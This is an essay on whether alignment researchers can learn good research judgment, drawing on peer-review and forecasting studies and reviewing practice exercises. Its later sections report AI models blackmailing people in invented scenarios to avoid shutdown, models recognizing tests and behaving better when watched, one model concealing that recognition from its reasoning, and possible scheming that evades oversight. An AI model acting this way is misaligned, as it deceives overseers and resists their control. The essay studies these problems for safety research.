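If nobody knows the outcome, trainers can at least show how much the experts disagree. A single "expert answer" can hide a lack of consensus. If five people chose between projects A and B by tossing coins, at least four of them would agree 37.5% of the time. There would always be a majority, so trainees shown only the majority's choice would learn to match a random answer.

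This worry is realistic for alignment research, because the AI safety researchers Baig and colleagues studied agreed about pairs of proposals only slightly more often than chance. Showing trainees every vote and the reasons behind it would stop them from mistaking a narrow majority for a fact. It could also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values.

But disagreement doesn't show who is right, and a unanimous panel may share a mistake. If three experts expect a method to work on larger models and two don't, a trainee can learn both arguments and become less confident. She can't learn which argument to trust next time until someone tries the method on a larger model.

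## Do experienced researchers judge research better?

Researchers in other fields also disagree about proposals. They have reviewed papers and grants for decades, and the outcomes of many are known. These records are evidence on whether features of a proposal predict its results and whether experienced people use those features better than beginners. People can become skilled at judging research only if such predictive features exist, and if experience teaches that skill, senior people should show more of it.

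### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014, its program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, had two independent committees review about 10% of the submissions. They revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees did not know about the experiment.

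| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The third row shows how often two committees would disagree if each accepted the usual share of papers at random. At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, so they shared some standard, but swapping one for the other would still have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

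Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16% if we exclude cases in which a committee had noted that its decision could go the other way. But the committees had more trouble agreeing on which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, with three in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

Using a statistical model of public review scores, Huang (2026) estimates in *The Review Lottery* that disagreement at another conference, ICLR, was between 20% and 25% from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. Huang compared the model's estimate with the 2021 experiment and found it somewhat too optimistic.

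Authors know their own papers better than any reviewer, but they disagree about them too. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. The median author also put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, nearly three times the actual rate.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a review score is personal opinion. They split each score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers saw, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed general harshness or generosity, the other two parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores came from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers.

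The true share of opinion is probably higher than half. If it were half, the average scores from two committees of three reviewers would correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, but the correlation was 0.55. Huang's paper suggests this is because reviewers' scores move closer together when a committee discusses a paper, and a statistical model then counts that convergence as shared quality.

Disagreement between committees limits how accurate their scores can be, but scores that correlate at 0.55 between committees could still correlate with papers' real value at up to √0.55 ≈ 0.74. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees can agree and still be wrong, for example if both accepted the papers with the most references.

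### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

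Restriction of range may explain part of that difference, because papers mostly needed high scores to be accepted. Even so, a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variance, and the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers had also rated their confidence in each review. For accepted papers, this rating predicted citations better than the quality score did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers, and that other researchers later found those papers easier to use. If so, clarity was a useful cue to a paper's future influence that the quality scores mostly didn't reflect.

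### Grant scores and later output

Grant reviewing is closer to the choice between projects A and B, because nobody has done the work yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives applications a percentile score, with 0 as the best, and funds them roughly in that order. A 2015 analysis covered 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar track records, those that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers had therefore noticed something that a CV would not show.

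In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. If one grant had above-average citations and another had below-average citations, the more cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

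The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a drop of 15% is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations. The reviewers' insight was real, but a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variance in citations.

Both analyses cover only funded grants. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers may be much better at separating sound applications from seriously flawed ones, but nobody can see what the rejected projects would have produced if funded.

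### Seniority and training

Unlike these studies, a 2018 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope compared experienced judges with beginners, using outcomes that could be measured exactly. Online workers pressed keys under various incentives, and 208 academic experts predicted how hard people would work under 15 of them. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But experts with a higher academic rank, more citations or more knowledge of the topic were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts made more accurate forecasts than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives, which is what someone choosing between options needs to do.

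In that study, senior academics' standing was a poor guide to how well they could predict the results of an experiment. But nobody was choosing what to research, and predicting key presses may draw on everyday knowledge of people as much as on science.

Training reviewers has had small effects. In a randomized trial published in 2004, Sara Schroter and colleagues gave reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. They sent all the reviewers papers with nine major errors inserted. Trained reviewers found about three of the errors and untrained reviewers about two. Six months later the advantage was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection, so the training may have made them harsher as well as more observant. The trial didn't test whether they became better at judging which research was worth doing.

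### Journal editors and AI models

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) compared people at different career stages with AI models. They reduced 120 recent management articles to short pitches that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They asked both the people and the models which of four journal tiers had published each article. They also trained several AI models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with the correct tier.

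| Who judged the pitches | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 48 journal editors and editorial board members | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 11 general AI models from March 2026 | 31.1% | |
| Best AI model trained on the task | 59.2% | |
| Guessing | 25% | |

The editors' average was 4.5 percentage points higher than the junior researchers', a gap that could be due to chance. Among the editors, neither career stage nor confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted accuracy. This is only weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because each editor rated just eight pitches. With so few, luck would typically move the score of someone with a true accuracy of 36% by about 17 points in either direction.

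Much of the trained model's 17.6-point lead over the editors may come from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie. Gong and colleagues also gave some models the simpler task of picking which of two pitches came from the better journal. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time before training and 84% after, and other untrained models scored between 74% and 79%. Yet general models did little better than chance at naming a pitch's exact tier, and one put 87% of the pitches into a single tier.

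The editors may have had the same difficulty. They agreed moderately on how to rank the pitches but hardly at all on the categories. They had not seen thousands of labelled examples, as the trained model had, and editors normally judge an article with its methods and results in front of them. Nobody gave the editors the two-pitch task, so we don't know how they would have compared on it.

### Predicting citations

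Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, based on their titles and abstracts. Training on about 720,000 such pairs raised one model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a larger model without this training, reached 81.6%. On papers from 2025, published after those in the training set, the trained model scored 83.1%.

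These results have no human comparison, so they don't show whether the models beat researchers. Tong and colleagues also chose pairs with a large gap in citations, which makes the task easier than most real choices between ideas.

### AI models choosing their own research

Other 2026 studies had AI models propose research. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models searched the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues judged these by how closely they resembled the papers that human researchers published in the same areas in 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely those papers resembled one another. The proposals' resemblance to the papers was about 26% of that baseline in the literature cited and 18% in ideas. The proposals matched the papers on problems and motivations much more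 often than on concrete approaches.

The comparison favours the humans, who could read one another's work during 2026, while the models' literature ended in 2025. A low match could also mean that the models had good ideas nobody else had thought of. Zhong and colleagues checked this by having experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, so most were probably weak.

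In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether models can pick the best of their own ideas. Six models, working alone and in teams, read seven new papers on language processing. In each run, a model proposed five small experiments, ranked them and gave the probability that each result would pass a threshold set in advance. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, which avoids the recruiter's problem of never seeing how rejected candidates would have done.

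Three AI auditors, two of which were also contestants, judged the finished experiments after seeing the results. The model's top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, the models often chose the option they had written first, and Kanke found no evidence that their choices were better than always taking that option (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15). No human researchers did the same task.

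Baig and colleagues turned their AI safety proposals into a test for models, using human preferences as the standard. They kept 92 pairs in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal well above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The 77% applies only to pairs chosen for their clear winners, so it doesn't show how often safety researchers agree in general.

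### What a correct prediction proves

Researchers can use machine predictions to check environmental validity without relying on experts' track records. If any system predicts an outcome from a proposal better than chance, the proposal must contain cues related to that outcome, even if no human expert has learned to use them.

A system may fail even when the cues exist, so its failure doesn't show that they are missing. General AI models did little better than chance at naming the tiers of the management pitches, but a small model trained on labelled examples got 59% of the same pitches right. The outcome is therefore at least as predictable as the best system's accuracy indicates, and may be more predictable.

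An abstract describes finished work, so a model that predicts citations from it may be using the results, which nobody has when choosing a project. Gong and colleagues removed the results from their pitches, but whoever wrote the framing already knew how the study had turned out. NIH reviewers and the models in Kanke's study made their judgments before anyone did the work, so their predictions are better evidence that proposals contain usable cues. The forecasts from Kanke's models had an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had passed.

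Even if cues exist, people may be unable to learn them, because a reviewer might see the outcomes of only a few dozen proposals in a decade. A model can be trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs and can combine many weak cues consistently. That consistency is also how simple formulas matched or beat clinicians.

### Predictions of what a community valued

Citations and journal ranks reflect what researchers and editors valued, and the quality of the research is only one reason they value a paper. Suppose a method for detecting deception becomes fashionable, and researchers working on it cite one another for five years before someone discovers that it detects the subject of the text instead. A model trained on those citations would have learned that papers about the method get cited. It would score well on tests of citation prediction, but its recommendations would lead newcomers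 to work on a method that doesn't detect deception.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on publication records may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant ideas. Such a model's predictions could also be self-fulfilling, like those of Hogarth's doctor about typhoid. If researchers used the model to choose projects, more of them would work on the topics it rated highly, and papers on those topics would get more citations.

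An experiment's result is a firmer target for prediction because it doesn't depend on whether anyone admires the study. For the researcher choosing between projects, the forecasts in Kanke's study are therefore the most relevant evidence that descriptions of planned work contain useful clues, at least about whether a project like A will give a positive result. None of these studies measured whether a project's conclusions held for AI systems built later, so they can't show whether anything in project B's proposal would predict how well its conclusions will hold.

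## What feedback does alignment research give?

Alignment researchers have to make several kinds of judgment about the same piece of work. They can score a forecast about a small experiment within days, but nobody can yet score a forecast about whether the project's conclusions will hold for AI systems that don't exist.

Suppose she is developing a method for detecting deceptive answers from an AI model. She would get very different feedback on five judgments about it:

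| Judgment | When she finds out | How clear the answer is | Relevance to much more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the experiment work? | Hours to weeks | Very clear, if she defines success beforehand | Low, since a trivial experiment can also work |
| Will the finding replicate? | Weeks to months, if anyone tries | Fairly clear, though a failed replication may have used a different set-up | Moderate, since a false finding is unlikely to help |
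| Will other researchers value it? | Days for comments, months for reviews, years for citations | Easy to count, but reviewers often disagree | Depends on how well those researchers judge |
| Will it help with current models? | Weeks to months | Fairly clear, if the tests measure the right thing | Disputed |
| Will it hold for much more capable systems? | Years, perhaps too late to act on | Possibly unclear even then | This is the question itself |

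The delays are rough and vary from project to project.

The answer in the last row may stay unclear even after the more capable systems arrive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, explains why in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When people can read a record of what a model did and see what went wrong, they can try a fix and check whether it worked. A system smarter than its overseers may do things they can't follow, with faults too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger thinks people can still check current models directly.

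If alignment researchers' expertise is fractionated, like that of auditors, the table suggests where they are likely to be skilled. After a few years, a researcher may have seen the results of hundreds of experiments and become good at predicting which ones will work. But she will have seen no results for the judgment in the last row. Her success at predicting experiments may still make her confident in that judgment, because both draw on the same knowledge of AI models.

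### How many choices would it take to show skill?

Suppose a researcher picks the better of two projects 60% of the time, and someone always tells her afterwards which was better. She wants to show that she is doing better than a coin toss, using the usual 5% significance threshold. To have an 80% chance of succeeding, she needs this many choices:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

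The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The denominator is the gap between her accuracy and the coin's. She therefore needs roughly 200 scored choices, which would take about 50 years at four a year. After five years she would have made 20 choices and got about 12 right, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 25% of the time.

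A researcher who was right 80% of the time would need only about 20 choices to show that she was doing better than chance. But NIH reviewers ranked highly cited grants above less cited ones only about 54% of the time. At that accuracy, a researcher would need more than 1,200 choices, which would take 300 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because usually nobody carries out the project she rejected. Fifty researchers who each make four choices a year could reach 200 in one year, but this would show only whether the group beats chance, not which members do. By contrast, a researcher who predicts the results of five small experiments a week will have 200 scored predictions in 40 weeks.

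People can learn from fewer choices than they would need to prove their skill. If a project fails because its test data contained an obvious flaw, one failure is enough to teach a researcher to look for that flaw. The same failure is weaker evidence that she picked the wrong problem.

### Forecasts that have had time to be wrong

Unusually, Hubinger has revisited risk estimates he presented in early 2024. He had described three ways a model might come to pursue the wrong goals and given each a probability of becoming a catastrophic problem.

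| How the problem might arise | Estimate in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| From reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, if it brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Researchers have met only versions that are easy to detect |
| From reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining resources and power | 20–25% | Researchers have hardly met it yet |

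After nearly two years, he had useful evidence mainly about the risk he had considered least likely. Even a definite answer about that risk would hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones. If pretraining never causes a catastrophe, a forecast of 7.5% has a squared error of 0.0056, and a forecast of 2% has one of 0.0004.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, got feedback sooner. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls being so worried in 2025 about deception and cheating in models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning that he wrote an internal memo. Later models behaved much better, and he now says the memo "didn't age well." This feedback was about current models, though. Leike describes alignment work so far as "on easy mode" because researchers can still read and understand what models produce.

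### Approval and benchmarks

Prompt feedback can also be misleading. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares his field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. If most reviewers also favor problems that are easy to work on, their approval is poor evidence that a project addresses the right problem. *What just happened?* also blames social pressure, arguing that fear of criticizing powerful people stopped the alignment community from exposing motivated reasoning, especially within AI companies.

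Both are opinions from people with strong views about the field, and neither measures how often approval misleads. Approval could also be biased the other way, since readers who expect alignment to fail may be too generous to pessimistic arguments.

Benchmarks can reward hiding a problem instead of solving it. In the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so the number falls but customers are no better off. Wentworth argues that training a model on human ratings has the same weakness, because it removes the faults people notice and favours those they overlook.

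This could affect a choice between two training methods. In an invented example, a model gives 200 deceptive answers in 1,000, and reviewers notice 150 of them.

| | Deceptive answers noticed | Deceptive answers missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| After method 1 | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| After method 2 | 5 | 120 | 125 |

A researcher who sees only the first column will choose method 2, although it leaves almost twice as many deceptive answers as method 1. If she does this repeatedly, she will become more confident and worse at choosing methods. She could measure how many deceptive answers the reviewers miss by planting some herself, but only for kinds of deception she has thought of.

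### Models that suspect a test

Another problem with testing AI models is that they may recognize the tests. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, describes an early case in which a model remarked in perhaps 1% or 2% of runs that the situation could be a test of whether it would abandon its goal. Signs of this awareness were significantly stronger in OpenAI's o3, and some alignment training at least doubled them. According to a summary of the talk, reducing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour, and increasing it had the opposite effect.

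A useless training method can look helpful if it makes a model suspect tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 20% of the time, researchers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If training doubles how often it suspects a test and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%. The researchers would see a drop of more than a fifth, but the model would be just as likely to misbehave when it thought the situation was real.

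*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that models' ability to recognize when they are being tested is becoming more common and harder to detect. Its most recent example is Anthropic's Mythos, which behaved as if it recognized a test but did not mention this in its written reasoning.

*Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), written by someone who had spent six months building alignment tests full time, argues that the best models are not very aware of tests and that people mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness. A model that suspected tests everywhere, rather than recognizing real ones, would also suspect one in real use. Its good behaviour in tests might then be fairly representative, at least until something convinced it that the situation was real.

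What kind of test a model suspects matters too. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of one open model, Qwen3-32B. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Therefore, a researcher who only counts how often a model mentions a test can't tell which way her results are biased.

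### Findings that did and did not carry over

Some alignment findings have held for later models. In 2025, researchers found that many leading models would blackmail people in invented scenarios to avoid a shutdown, an example of what they call agentic misalignment. Leike reports that Anthropic made training examples and other material to address this. The measured rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and stayed there in the models that followed.

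A model that recognized the scenarios as tests could have produced the same result. Leike has some evidence against this explanation. Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, and the finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. But Anthropic did not compare it with a later model trained without the new material, so nobody can tell how much of the lasting improvement came from this fix. The researchers also knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to remove.

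Anthropic has tested more directly whether methods carry over to larger models. AI agents developed methods for reducing ten known alignment failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked with. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

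The human researchers may have needed more than eight hours, so this is not a fair test of everything they know. It still suggests that good judgment about what to try is less valuable when ideas are easy to try and a reliable score shows which ones worked. Anthropic limits its conclusion to well-characterized failures, which leaves out problems that nobody can yet score.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave one set of models extra training on documents about aligned AI and another set extra training on documents about misaligned AI. The two sets behaved differently on tests that resembled the documents. In ordinary chat tests, both did better than models without the extra training, by similar amounts. When the models acted as agents, the extra training made no difference.

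Documents about misaligned AI improved behaviour in chat as much as documents about aligned AI did, which suggests that the documents' message was not what helped. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning influenced behaviour more than the documents did on every test that differed from them. The study tested whether the effects of training carried over to new situations, not to a later generation of models. Still, a researcher who had stopped after the first set of tests would have had feedback that was quick and clear but misleading.

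### Can researchers learn from present systems?

Experienced researchers draw very different conclusions from this record. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who has found that some methods of overseeing AI work better than he expected but warns that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far surpass people.

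The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for learning from present systems in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, his 2025 response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He expects AI to improve continuously, passing human level at different times in different skills. He also expects companies to give each generation somewhat more responsibility, as they might promote an intern to junior and then senior jobs. If models were developing hidden goals, the early ones would be bad at hiding them, just as they are imperfect at everything else. Researchers would therefore see progressively larger failures and could learn which remedies keep working as models improve. Barak accepts that people might explain those failures away, but they would have had many chances to learn from them.

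Leike adds that researchers only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust. They can check its work because it is in their own field. The AI could then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the decisive test comes only when AI systems can kill everyone, and that nobody can run this test in advance. In a supplement to their book, which a reader quoted in the comments on Barak's review, they imagine making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still stop him, so his behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to make an AI believe it had such power, but they would need an untested theory of how AI minds work and change to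 know whether it would think the same way when it really did.

On this view, researchers' methods have to work the first time a failure would be fatal, whether AI improves gradually or suddenly. Even the difficulty of the problem may not matter much. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes developers who align one model and then scale up to superintelligence, where their techniques fail because of problems that a little tinkering would have fixed.

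Wentworth argues more broadly that trial and error can fail even without a sudden leap or a deceptive AI. People may not ask the right question. In his example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works, and never thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Harm may also be slow to appear, as with leaded petrol, which improved engines long before anyone could see the damage across a population. People who lack the knowledge to judge a problem often can't tell which experts to believe, either.

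Wentworth still wants feedback, but he seeks it by checking his theory against ordinary physical systems. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he argues that trial and error usually works well only where a sound theory has already narrowed the search. He is developing a theory of which concepts any intelligent system would use to describe the world. For a gas in a box, the theory should pick out the few quantities, such as total energy and volume, that remain useful for prediction after the molecules have collided many times. Testing the theory on a gas gives feedback much sooner than waiting for a superintelligence, but it is a surrogate task too, because a theory could be right about gases and not help anyone find a concept such as kindness inside an AI.

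The two sides disagree more about how far lessons from present models extend than about whether people can learn anything from them. Suppose each new generation of models has a one-in-three chance of defeating a method. The method would still work on five generations in a row about 13% of the time. Barak could reasonably say that a longer run of successes would be more convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the calculation treats every generation as an equally hard test, and that a generation able to take over would be a much harder one.

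One commenter on Barak's review considers the possibility that models above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but only models far above that level could take over. Researchers could then study only schemers too weak to hide their intentions, and these may differ from the dangerous ones precisely because they get caught. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak says that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. He considers the absence of significant scheming so far to be perhaps the most important good news about AI safety.

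Unfortunately, that good news doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it. Barak will have more reason for confidence if researchers keep finding little scheming or catching clumsy schemers, but his opponents expect much the same results until models can hide their scheming. A detection method's clear failure on a current model would be more informative, because it would show that the method doesn't work even under easy conditions. Project A could therefore give the researcher good evidence against the method it tests. If the method passes, she still has to decide how much to trust it on far more capable models, which is the question behind project B.

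## How could alignment researchers train their judgment?

Several people in the alignment field have proposed ways to practise research judgment on something related that gives quicker feedback.

### A mentor's rating in place of a result

Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, suggests in *Research Taste Exercises* that researchers supplement the few results they get from slow projects with a lot of lower-quality feedback. In his first exercise, a researcher lists her ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses their disagreements with the mentor. She could get 20 ratings in an afternoon, while carrying out 20 ideas at two a year would take ten years.

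As with an expert panel, the ratings are only as good as the mentor's judgment. If a mentor picks the better of two projects 60% of the time, and a researcher learns to match 80% of his a choices, equally often when he is right and when he is wrong, she will be right 56% of the time. If three such mentors made independent mistakes, their majority view would be right about 65% of the time. But mentors in a small field have often read the same papers and worked together, so they may make the same mistakes.

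Some researchers who responded to Olah distrusted mentors altogether. Christian Szegedy said he had made most of his errors when he listened to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas others had called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since few people ask for advice from someone who ignored his mentors and failed.

Olah also recommends that a researcher watch what happens when other people try an idea she has had too. This can show her how some of the ideas she passed over turned out, whereas a recruiter rarely learns how rejected applicants turned out. But many failures go unpublished. Suppose other teams try 20 of her ideas and eight work. If the teams publish all eight successes but only three of the 12 failures, she will see a success rate of 73% instead of 40%. She could reduce this bias by asking the teams what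 else they tried.

Olah's other exercises include interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, reading the history of science, and making the best case for a rival school of research. These may give a researcher better ideas, but they don't show whether her judgments are right. Olah calls himself "hardly an expert" but thinks exercises like these helped him and a few people he mentored.

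### Learning more from each result

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, uses "taste" more broadly to mean the intuition behind every open-ended decision in a project, such as whether to run another experiment after an odd result. He compares it to a neural network that performs badly at first and needs a lot of training data. Since researchers get little data about their big decisions, he wants them to learn more from each piece of data.

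Before asking a mentor for advice, a researcher can predict what he will say. If she is wrong, she restates his reasoning in her own words until she understands it. She can also predict a paper's results before reading them. When her own project ends, she compares the outcome with her written predictions and asks whether it came from luck, how well she did the work or her choice of project.

Predicting a mentor's advice is much like ShadowBox, but with one expert instead of a panel. Writing the predictions down protects her from hindsight bias. The post-mortem is less reliable, because a single project rarely shows which of the three explanations is right.

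Nanda expects people to learn to design experiments much faster than to choose projects, but he thinks improving at one kind of research decision often helps with the others. That is plausible where the decisions draw on the same knowledge of AI models, though experts in other fields are often good at one task and poor at a closely related one. Nanda also warns that people usually feel sure of their intuitions long before those intuitions are accurate. He says his own intuitive recommendations have a decent hit rate but gives no figures.

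### Inventing feedback loops

Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts with exercises further from research. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he argues that people can learn to think better even about problems with poor feedback if they invent feedback loops and then practise a lot. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little mathematics. He tried to reach 95% confidence in each answer before checking it, then worked out how he could have solved the puzzle better. He graded himself mainly on what he had learned about thinking.

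Arnold also kept asking whether he was getting better at the puzzles and, more importantly, at his job. Some people at his early workshops started instead with a skill they lacked at work and looked for an exercise to build it. He chose physics puzzles because they were easy to get, and said he would consider the project a failure if it hadn't produced much better exercises within six months. He accepts that most of this is purposeful practice, since nobody yet knows which methods work.

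One reader tried the approach on the puzzle video game *Snakebird*. After about 30 ordinary levels, the reader beat all six bonus levels, which had seemed impossible. This is near transfer within one game, and because the reader had not put much effort into the reflection, playing without it might have worked as well.

Arnold also sketched an experiment in which people would spend months on problems from several very different fields, in random order. If the practice carries over, people who meet a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early. The random order helps because easy problems at the end could otherwise look like progress. But every problem would have a checkable answer, so the experiment would not test whether anyone got better at choosing research.

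He put the full version aside because his colleagues wanted to concentrate on LessWrong, he had no co-founder, and the people he most wanted as participants couldn't commit full time. He planned a part-time club instead. He set the standard that people should be able to tell whether the club is helping in *Raemon’s Deliberate (“Purposeful?”) Practice Club* (2023), which he wrote under the name Raemon.

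### Objections to Arnold's approach

One reader objected that alignment is too new a field for this. A feedback loop needs a goal and a way to check progress towards it, but alignment researchers don't agree on what "agency" or "deception" means. The reader argued that people in a young science have to stay confused for years while they work out what to ask, and that pressure for quick feedback makes them settle on a precise question too soon or move to an easier subject. Charles Darwin, for example, assumed that species were permanent when he set out on the *Beagle*, and it is hard to think of an exercise that would have made him doubt it.

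Arnold replied that he was proposing a way to train people, and that nobody should choose research by how quickly it gives feedback. He thinks too many researchers already do this by drifting towards experiments on current models. The alternative he sees is to follow one's curiosity for years and hope to have good taste, and he wants training to make that approach depend less on luck.

The critic's distinction between training and research is fair, and the historical evidence is mixed. He noted that Darwin used to predict rock formations before he reached them, and another sceptic conceded that Michael Faraday had excellent feedback as well as an excellent sense of what to ask next. But both men succeeded, so we can't tell from their stories which habits caused the success. The critic's point about puzzles is stronger, because a puzzle comes with the question already written and so gives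 no practice in deciding what to ask.

Another reader asked why anyone should practise puzzles instead of the skill they want to improve. Arnold agrees that direct practice is better for most purposes, but he makes an exception for alignment because the field has no established experts to copy.

Arnold had suggested about 15 minutes of focused practice a day, plus an occasional push of 20 to 40 hours on one skill. A later critic thought this was too little. The critic could name only two people, Nate Soares and Alex Turner, who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through this kind of training, and estimated that it takes a year or two of full-time effort. We can't judge how well the training works from two successes without knowing whether five people tried it or 500.

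Arnold concedes that there is no robust evidence that purposeful practice improves thinking about open-ended questions, and that his own progress wouldn't convince a sceptic. He asks what sceptics expect to work better, since researchers almost never learn from ordinary work whether it served its ultimate purpose. This is a sensible reason to try practising, though it better supports practising on one's own research decisions, which he also recommends, than solving physics puzzles.

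### Four questions about each exercise

The psychological research suggests asking four things about any of these exercises: whether the available cues predict the outcome, whether the feedback is accurate and prompt, how far the skill must transfer, and whose judgment is the standard.

| Exercise | Valid cues | Feedback | Transfer needed | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting or predicting a mentor's view of an idea | Some, at least for near-term results | Prompt, but true only of the mentor's opinion | Little | The mentor |
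| Watching others try one's ideas | Some, at least for near-term results | Slow, with many failures missing | Little | Other teams' results |
| Predicting papers' results | Some | Prompt, but with too few failures | Moderate, from predicting results to choosing questions | Published results |
| Post-mortems | Some, at least for near-term results | Prompt for experiments and slow for projects, with uncertain causes | Little | The researcher's own reading of the result |
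| Studying history and rival schools | Unknown | Often decades late, and selective | A lot | Historians and other scientists |
| Physics puzzles | Yes | True and immediate | A lot | The correct answer |

A researcher can use several of these exercises, as long as she doesn't treat their combined score as a measure of taste.

### A year of practice

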